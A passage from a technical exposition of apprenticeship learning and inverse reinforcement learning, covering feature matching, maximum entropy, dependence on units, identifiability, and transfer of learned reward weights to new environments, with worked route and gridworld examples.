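Zahavy and colleagues recognized that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimizes a function over a polytope by solving a series of linear problems. Known results for that algorithm remove the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds. A variant with "away steps" needs on the order of log(1/ε) rounds, although the constant depends on the shape of the polytope.

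The table shows why away steps can help. Route C has a 48% share after the first round but should end with 10%. The ordinary method can reduce that share only by adding more of other routes, while an away step takes probability from C directly. The variant with away steps converged faster in Zahavy and colleagues' tests on both a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator.

### Abbeel and Ng's experiments

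Abbeel and Ng first tested their method on 128-by-128 grids, divided into 64 square blocks. Each block had a feature that marked whether the agent was inside it, and about one block in ten had a positive reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction.

On average over 20 grids, the method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrated trajectories, far fewer than the theory requires. It needed even fewer when the researchers specified which blocks had a reward. A robot that copied the expert's recorded action, and acted randomly in any state the expert had not visited, needed far more demonstrations. A policy with the same action probabilities throughout each block never reached the expert's performance.

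The comparison somewhat favours Abbeel and Ng's method, because they scored the best policy in the list it returned. Someone who doesn't know the true reward can't reliably pick that policy.

In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled faster than the other traffic. The 15 features recorded which lane it was in, or which side of the road it had driven off, and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and a person then inspected the policies and picked one. The table shows three of the styles. "Nice" meant avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane, "nasty" meant hitting as many cars as possible, and "middle lane" meant staying in the middle lane regardless of other cars.

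| Style | Quantity | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstrator | 0.0000 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.598 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0001 | 0.090 | 0.229 | 0.604 |
| | Weight | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
| | Learned policy | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.320 | 0.576 |
| | Weight | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
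| Middle lane | Demonstrator | 0.060 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Learned policy | 0.054 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Weight | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the learned policies looked like the demonstrated styles every time. The features match closely for the middle-lane style but less well for the nasty one, where the learned policy spends 32% of its time in the middle lane and the expert spends 47%. The experiment had no true reward, so the researchers couldn't measure how much the mismatch reduced the policy's value.

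"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" notes that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but that its theory guarantees nothing about them. The middle-lane weights call for caution because they penalize the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left, although the demonstrator never entered either.

This difference probably reflects the policies the algorithm had already tried. In all five styles, the weights on the three lanes and the two off-road positions sum to zero, apart from rounding. They would do so if each weight were proportional to the demonstrator's share of time in that position minus the share under a mixture of earlier policies, because both sets of shares sum to one. The large penalty on the right lane would then mean that the earlier policies had spent a lot of time there.

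### Choosing among the policies that match

None of routes A, B and C has 1.5 minutes of gravel and 1.9 hills, so a robot limited to these routes has to mix them. Abbeel and Ng's robot picks one policy at random at the start and follows it to the end. With d features, d + 1 policies are enough to reach any achievable average, so three are enough here.

The guarantee applies to the average over these random picks. Some policy in the mixture must do at least as well as the average, but which policy does so depends on the weights. For the driver it is B, while for someone who enjoys hills and is indifferent to gravel it is C.

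A robot can also randomize at each decision instead of once at the start. Syed, Schapire and Bowling (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give a method that converts any mixture into a single policy of this kind. If the mixture picks policy j with probability p_j, and x_j(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy j takes action a in state s, the new policy is

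π(a|s) = Σ_j p_j x_j(s,a) / Σ_j p_j Σ_a' x_j(s,a').

The numerator is how often the mixture takes action a in state s, and the denominator is how often it visits s. Suppose again that turning right at a junction leads to B, while turning left leads to a second junction with a choice between A and C. A mixture of 20% A, 70% B and 10% C becomes a policy that turns right with probability 0.7 and, at the second junction, takes A with probability 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. This policy has the same feature expectations as the mixture.

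Several policies may match the same features. Suppose a road T, with the same gravel and hills as B, is also open. The robot can then split 70% of its trips between B and T in any way without changing its average features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the policy with the highest entropy, which splits those trips equally, because the features give no reason to prefer either road. Gleave and Toyer mention another reason for this choice: it minimizes the worst-case expected log loss when an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that match the features.

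Maximum entropy selects one policy, but the weights that come with it may still be wrong. Suppose the driver never takes T, purely out of habit, and still takes A, B and C on 20%, 70% and 10% of trips. The maximum-entropy policy takes B and T on 35% each, and the fitted penalties become

3a − 2b = ln(0.35/0.2) and 3b − a = ln(0.35/0.1),

which give (0.598, 0.617) instead of (1.093, 1.013). The robot mispredicts how often the driver takes each road, and its estimated weights are little more than half the original size. It nevertheless earns the same average reward as the driver under every pair of penalties. Ziebart and colleagues emphasize that the guarantee holds even when the demonstrations can't determine the reward.

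### Whether the guarantee depends on units

Neu and Szepesvári argue that the guarantee hides an assumption about the scale of the features. In their example, the expert's feature expectations are (0, m) and the robot's are (−ε, m), with m above zero. The paper prints the robot's second entry as zero, but the calculation that follows requires m. If the true weights are proportional to (λ₁, λ₂), then

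robot's value / expert's value = 1 − (λ₁/λ₂) × (ε/m).

For any fixed ε, this ratio falls without limit as λ₁ grows relative to λ₂. In the earlier example, with weights of 1,000 and 1, an error of 0.01 produced a loss of 10.

This example is consistent with the inequality. The weight vector has a length of about 1,000, so the inequality allows a gap of 10, exactly the gap here. But the example violates the assumption that the length of w is at most one.

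A ratio of values is also a questionable measure, because adding a fixed reward to every trip changes the ratio without changing any choice. But the objection also holds without a ratio. In the driving experiment, the nice demonstrator never hit a car, while the learned policy was in a collision 0.01% of the time. If these figures are shares of time, that is about 3.6 of the simulator's tenth-of-a-second steps per hour. This difference adds very little to the distance between the two sets of features, though a real driver would consider it serious.

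Exact matching does not depend on the features' units. If the robot and the driver average the same number of minutes on gravel, they also average the same number of seconds. Their feature averages still match after any linear transformation T of the features, because μ(π) = μ_E implies Tμ(π) = Tμ_E.

**Approximate matching depends on the units of the features.** Suppose the analyst measures gravel in hours, starts the projection method at A and sets ε to 0.02. After one round, the robot takes A on 62% of trips and C on 38%. It averages 2.48 minutes of gravel and 1.9 hills. Its gravel differs from the driver's by only 0.016 hours, so the algorithm stops. The robot never takes B, the driver's favourite route, and it earns 1.07 less per trip at the driver's weights. If gravel were measured in minutes, the same mixture would be 0.98 away from the driver's features, and the algorithm would continue.

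The inequality still holds with time measured in hours, but the length of the driver's weight vector rises from 1.49 to 65.6. The same value of ε therefore allows a much larger loss, and an analyst who doesn't know the weights can't tell how much larger.

Abbeel and Ng's requirement that features lie between 0 and 1 reduces the problem. If the analyst divides each feature by its largest value on the map, the original units cancel, but the scale then depends on the map. Adding one road with 40 minutes of gravel would make the gravel feature ten times smaller on every other road, so the same ε would permit ten times as large an error in minutes.

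A separate tolerance for each feature avoids the dependence on units. If the average of feature i is within δ_i of the expert's, the loss is at most

|w₁|δ₁ + … + |w_d|δ_d.

Switching from minutes to seconds multiplies the tolerance for gravel by 60 and divides its weight by 60, so the bound stays the same. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that maximum entropy with such tolerances is equivalent to fitting the weights with a lasso penalty whose strength for each feature depends on that feature's tolerance. The analyst still has to decide how accurately to match each feature. A tolerance based on sampling error is reasonable for statistical purposes, but it may be far too loose for rare collisions.

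### As good as the expert, and as bad

The inequality limits how much better the robot can do than the expert, as well as how much worse. Syed and Schapire point out that the robot will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly describes the method, in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, as imitation that reproduces every quirk the features can measure.

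If the driver's trips on A and C are mistakes, a robot that matches the driver's features loses as much reward as the driver does. To do better, it needs some information about the weights, but not their exact values. Knowing that they lie in the cone where B is best would be enough.

Syed and Schapire show that knowing the signs of the weights can also help. Their algorithm looks for the policy that improves most on the expert under the least favourable non-negative weights. If the observer knows that the driver dislikes both gravel and hills, a robot following this policy takes A on 12% of trips and B on 88%. It averages 1.36 minutes of gravel and 1.76 hills, which is 0.14 less of each than the driver, so it does at least as well under every pair of non-negative penalties. The exact mixture depends on the units, but taking A on between 5% and about 17% of trips, and B on the rest, is also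 no worse than the driver's average in either feature. An observer who doesn't know the signs can't rely on this, because a driver who enjoys hills would be worse off.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot can match the expert. Christiano describes a video game where the human sometimes collects a star but the robot can't learn to. The algorithm may then give stars a high weight, because they distinguish the human from the robot. A robot trained on that weight may pursue stars unsuccessfully and score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

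Even a perfect match holds only on average over the starting states in the demonstrations. Suppose a driver starts half of their trips at home and half at work, with routes like A, B and C available from both. The driver takes A from home and C from work, while the robot does the reverse. Their average features are identical, but with penalties of (1, 1) the robot earns 1 less on every trip from home and 1 more on every trip from work. If all trips later start at home, the robot does worse than the driver.

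Matching averages doesn't guarantee matching the variation between trips, either. On the road with 1.5 minutes of gravel and 1.9 hills, the robot gets a reward of −3.56 every time, while the driver's rewards range from −3.12 to −5.06 across trips. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) aims to match the whole distribution of total rewards. For a linear reward with unknown weights, it treats each feature as a separate reward, but warns that the set of policies to consider might then be too large.

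If the roads change, the expert's old feature expectations may no longer be a suitable target, or even achievable. The robot then needs the weights to decide which new route is best.

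## Using learned weights in a new environment

Weights that agree about every route the driver has faced can still disagree about a new one.

### Two new routes

Suppose the council closes routes A, B and C and opens two others:

F = (3, 1), G = (1, 3).

F has a total penalty of 3a + b and G has a total penalty of a + 3b, so F is better whenever b is larger than a. The trips of the driver who always took B showed only that b/a lies between 1/3 and 3/2, so either route could be better.

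With the maximum-margin penalties, (5, 4), the total penalty is 19 for F and 17 for G, so a robot that uses them takes G. But the driver's real penalties might be (1, 1.4), which also make B the best of the old routes. The total is then 4.4 for F and 5.2 for G. The robot's choice has an 18% higher total penalty, and the difference is as bad for the driver as 48 seconds of gravel.

Other new choices don't carry this risk. If the new routes were (4, 1) and (1, 3), they would differ by three minutes of gravel and two hills, just as A and B do, so every driver who prefers B to A would take the second one. In general, an optimal driver's trips settle a new comparison exactly when the difference between the new routes is a sum of non-negative multiples of the observed differences.

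For the soft-optimal driver, 100 trips gave an estimated b/a of 0.927 with a standard error of 0.071. The robot would again take G, although the estimate is only about one standard error below 1, the ratio at which F and G tie. A mistake this close to the tie would reduce the reward only slightly, because the rewards of F and G differ by 2|a − b|.

### When duplicate features separate

The observer who recorded both gravel and dust could learn only that a + 2c ≈ 1.093. Ridge gives (a, c) = (0.219, 0.437), while lasso gives (0, 0.546). The choice between them makes no difference on any new road where each minute of gravel still raises two units of dust.

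Suppose the robot must choose between a paved road past a quarry, with two units of dust and no gravel or hills, and a clean road with one hill. The hilly road has a reward of −1.01 under both sets of weights. The quarry road has a reward of −0.87 under the ridge weights and −1.09 under the lasso weights, so the ridge robot takes the quarry road and the lasso robot takes the hilly road.

### Shaping terms under new dynamics

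A shaping term can become harmful even if the map stays the same. Let E₀ be the expectation under the old transition probabilities and E₁ the expectation under the new ones. The old shaping term then splits into two parts:

η(s) − γE₀[η(s')] = {η(s) − γE₁[η(s')]} + γ{E₁[η(s')] − E₀[η(s')]}.

The expression in the first pair of braces is a shaping term in the new environment, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The rest acts as a real reward for any action that leads to a different state than it did in the original environment.

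The two-state agent's true weights on being in state 1, switching and arriving in state 1 are (1, −1, 0), but (−1, −1, 1.8) produce the same behaviour. Suppose an engineer uses the second set to fill in a table of rewards for each state and action. The door between the states then jams, so an agent that tries to leave state 2 stays there. The table still gives each attempt −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, because the engineer calculated the arrival bonus when the door worked. An agent that maximizes this reward keeps trying to leave forever and gets a total true reward of −10, while staying still would earn 0.

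If the door jams on only one attempt in a hundred, the false bonus is 0.018 per attempt, so a small change in the dynamics does little damage here.

The engineer could also avoid the error by awarding the bonus only when the agent actually arrives. Failed attempts would then earn −1 under both sets of weights. The feature for being in state 1, minus 0.9 times the feature for arriving there, is a shaping term however the door behaves, as long as the discount factor stays at 0.9.

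### What transfer to every nearby environment requires

Theorem 4.12 in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact condition for safe transfer when the reward is a fixed table over states and actions. The analyst chooses a class of possible rewards, such as the reward span, and keeps those that explain the expert. Under every set of transition probabilities close to the old one, and for every threshold in the safety constraints, these rewards all lead to the same behaviour if and only if each equals the true reward plus a constant. This holds however narrowly the analyst defines "close".

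The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Some behaviour satisfies the expert's safety constraints with room to spare.
- The expert maximizes reward minus a strictly convex penalty, so its best behaviour is unique.
- The penalty is smooth and becomes infinitely steep as the use of any action approaches zero, as it does with an entropy bonus.
- The analyst's class contains the true reward.

The states, actions and discount factor stay the same, and the analyst knows the expert's behaviour exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an optimal driver who takes B every day.

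For linear rewards without binding constraints, the condition for transfer is that Φv is constant for every unidentified direction v. Collinear features meet this condition because their Φv is zero, and new transition probabilities don't change Φ. Collinear features can prevent transfer only when the new environment adds rows to Φ, as the quarry road did. Passing the single-environment rank test is sufficient for transfer, since it rules out every non-zero shaping term in the span of the features. If the reward is unrestricted and there is more than one state, transfer in this sense is impossible.

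One direction of the proof is immediate because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. For the other direction, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first loosen the safety thresholds until none binds, so that shaping is the only remaining ambiguity. A reward that transfers to two environments must then differ from the true reward by a term that counts as shaping in both.

They construct two environments that share only constant shaping terms. In one, action 1 keeps the agent in place and action 2 moves it one step along a chain of states, which ends in a state that the agent can't leave. In the other, the two actions swap roles. Suppose that potentials η and ζ give the same shaping term in the two environments, and write η⁺ and ζ⁺ for their values one step along the chain. The two actions require

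η − γη = ζ − γζ⁺

η − γη⁺ = ζ − γζ.

Adding these equations and writing δ for η − ζ gives 2δ = γ(δ + δ⁺). Since γ is below 1, δ must be zero, so the potentials are equal. Substituting η = ζ into either equation gives η = η⁺, so the potential is the same in every state and the shaping term is constant.

These environments may be very different from the old one, so the last step mixes a small fraction of each into the old transition probabilities. The mixed environments have only constants in common if a certain determinant, which is a polynomial in that fraction, isn't zero. The polynomial isn't zero when the fraction is 100%, so it has finitely many roots, and arbitrarily small fractions avoid them.

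Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the theorem doesn't immediately extend to rewards that depend on the next state. Such rewards have a further ambiguity, because two features with the same average over next states in the old environment may have different averages in the new one.

### Removing a safety rule

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested transfer in the 36-cell grid where they had compared features for the boundary cells with features for all cells. A move reached the intended cell 90% of the time and a random neighbour otherwise. The reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. Safety rules barred the expert from spending more than 2% of its discounted time in either of two rectangles.

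The researchers inferred rewards from the expert's exact behaviour, once accounting for the rules and once ignoring them, and then removed the rules. The table shows how far the resulting policies fell short of the best policy in reward per step, including the entropy bonus.

| Features | Rules during inference | Loss with rules | Loss without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary cells | Known | About 0 | About 0 |
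| All cells | Known | About 0 | 0.0017 |
| Boundary cells | Ignored | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All cells | Ignored | 0.010 | 0.59 |

When the researchers ignored the rules, the larger set of features had the smaller loss before they removed the rules but the larger loss afterwards, so a good fit in the old environment was a poor guide to transfer. The extra features probably let the method explain the expert's caution by assigning low rewards to the restricted cells, and those false penalties would have remained after the rules were gone.

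The loss of 0.0017 is small even though the features for all cells fail the rank test. Failing the test means that at least one reward that fits will transfer badly, but an algorithm may still find one that transfers well. The experiment changed only the safety rules, so it provides no evidence about transfer to new transition probabilities.

### What a second expert adds

Suppose the observer also sees a second soft-optimal expert with the same reward in a different environment. A change v in the weights must now leave both experts' behaviour unchanged, so

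Φv = (E − γ₁P₁)η₁ = (E − γ₂P₂)η₂

for some potentials η₁ and η₂. Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues puts these equations into one matrix:

M = [E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂, 0]
  [E − γ₁P₁, 0, Φ].

With n states and d features, the number of unidentified directions is 2n + d − rank M. If M has rank 2n + d, the two experts determine every weight. If the features are linearly independent but can express a constant, the rank is at most 2n + d − 1, and at that rank the experts determine the reward up to a constant.

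The environments can differ only in the experts' patience. In the two-state example, the experts might have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Three sets of weights gave identical behaviour at 0.9, but at 0.5 they predict different probabilities of leaving state 2:

| Weights | Leaves state 2, γ = 0.9 | Leaves state 2, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 60% | 41% |
| (0, −1, 0.9) | 60% | 54% |
| (−1, −1, 1.8) | 60% | 65% |

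The less patient expert gives more weight to a bonus for arriving than to later rewards for being there. M has rank 7 here, which equals 2·2 + 3, so the two experts together determine all three weights.

A second discount factor determines an unrestricted reward up to a constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones with the same expected next value under every action. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition determines whether one expert reveals a reward that depends only on the state. The chessboard grid therefore does not meet this condition.

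In their experiments, two environments with 18 states, five actions and random transition probabilities were enough to identify an unrestricted reward up to a constant for all 100 random seeds. In a grid of 100 cells, they identified the reward from experts whose moves had different probabilities of ending in an unintended cell, and from experts who differed only in their discount factors.

The rank calculation is sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. For unrestricted rewards, Rolland and colleagues give a check that uses the second-smallest singular value of the test matrix (they call it an eigenvalue, although the matrix isn't square). If the estimated transition matrix for each action is within ε of the true one, the conclusion holds when this value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With four actions and a discount factor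 of 0.9, the value must exceed about 2.5ε.

**Transfer without full identification.** An analyst who has a particular new environment in mind needs less than Theorem 4.12 requires. Rolland and colleagues prove that two old environments generalize to a third exactly when an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. For a linear reward and one old environment, the same reasoning gives the condition

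rank M = n + rank[Φ, E − γ₁P₁],

where the second environment in M is the new one. Both sides then imply the same number of unidentified directions. In the two-state example, the right-hand side is 2 + 4 = 6 and the left-hand side is 7, so weights learned only from the patient expert may fail for an impatient one.

In the model of a firm's investments, observing two experts left an unrestricted reward ambiguous. The productivity shocks had a standard deviation of 0.02 in one expert's environment and 0.04 in the other's. Rolland and colleagues found that the learned rewards still transferred to an environment with a standard deviation of 0.6.

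### Choosing informative tasks

An observer who can choose the second environment should choose one where the remaining weights predict different behaviour. In the route example, offering F and G does this. Before the choice, b/a is known to lie between 1/3 and 3/2. If the driver takes F, then b is at least as large as a, so b/a lies between 1 and 3/2, and the maximum-margin estimate moves from 0.8 to 1.25. If the driver takes G, b/a lies between 1/3 and 1. Offering (4, 1) and (1, 3) instead would not narrow the range.

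The best task also depends on the kind of expert and on what the observer wants to learn. After 100 trips by the soft-optimal driver, the standard error was 0.21 for the overall size of the penalties and 0.071 for b/a. Another 100 trips with only F and G open would reduce the standard error for b/a to 0.056 but hardly change the standard error for size. If the driver chose between (1, 2) and (2, 3) instead, the standard error for size would fall to 0.16 and the standard error for b/a would hardly change. An optimal driver would always take (1, 2), so the observer would learn nothing new from that choice.

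Rolland and colleagues describe two papers, by Amin and Singh in 2016 and by Amin, Jiang and Singh in 2017, in which the learner chooses its environments and recovers the reward up to a constant. In the 2017 paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent acts for a person in a series of tasks, and the person corrects it when its behaviour is far from optimal. According to Huang and colleagues, the paper bounds the number of corrections with the ellipsoid method, which encloses the possible weights in a shrinking ellipsoid.

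*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that selects environments in two phases. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward. It then collects demonstrations in the environments where they should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. The paper proves a guarantee for transfer to any dynamics, and the rate at which the error falls doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In its experiments, active selection greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

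### Planning for the worst consistent weights

When no further demonstrations are available, a robot can plan for all the consistent weights at once. Huang and colleagues choose the policy whose lowest value over those weights is as high as possible:

maximize over policies π the minimum over consistent w of w·μ(π).

They treat this as a game between the robot and an adversary who chooses the weights. In each round of their practical algorithm, the robot plans for the sum of the adversary's earlier weights plus random noise. The adversary chooses the consistent weights that are worst for the sum of the robot's earlier feature totals plus random noise. After T rounds, the robot picks one of its policies at random. With high probability, its worst-case value falls short of the best possible value by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√T.

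This rule can choose differently from the expert even when the environment has not changed. In an example from the paper, the expert's route earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a different route earns 90 under both. If the expert's route may earn up to 25 less than the best route, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice. The robot takes the other route because it earns 90 under either reward, while the expert's route could earn only 70.

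Huang and colleagues trained an expert on a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, then placed the robot on a 50-by-50 grid with a fifth type. The robot avoided the unfamiliar terrain completely and used the other four in proportions similar to the expert's. This is the same kind of caution as in the lava experiment.

A second experiment showed a drawback of this caution. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue block on the left of the track and a yellow one on the right. An expert who had seen only the blue block avoided it. A robot that learned from this expert stayed in a narrow range between the two blocks, avoiding the yellow one only because it had no information about it. When the robot also learned from an expert who had travelled past the yellow block, it moved over a wider range to the right.

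The worst case is meaningless without a limit on the weights, because multiplying bad weights by a large number makes them worse. Huang and colleagues limit each weight to between −1 and 1, which makes the answer depend on the units of the features. The table applies these limits to the driver who always takes B. Its last column uses a different rule, which minimizes the largest possible loss compared with the better route.

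| Units | Highest cost of F | Highest cost of G | Worst-case choice | Share of trips on F that minimizes the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes and hills | 4 | 4 | Tie | 1/3 |
| Minutes and tenths of a hill | 4.5 | 5.5 | F | 3/7 |
| Seconds and hills | 10 | 6 | G | 1/7 |

The driver's behaviour is the same in every row, but the choice of units can change which road the robot takes. Minimizing the largest loss gives less erratic choices here, though they also depend on the units.

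Lazzati and Metelli object similarly to methods that minimize the largest loss over a bounded set of rewards, since it is unclear what bias the choice of bounds introduces. They add that these methods can be too conservative and are generally hard to compute. Methods that plan for an arbitrary reward that fits are often too optimistic, so Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the rewards. But their prior, which makes every policy equally likely in the old environment, may favour some policies in the new one. Averaging doesn't protect the driver with penalties (1, 1.4) either, because the average within the reward span had b/a = 0.8, and a robot that used it would take G.
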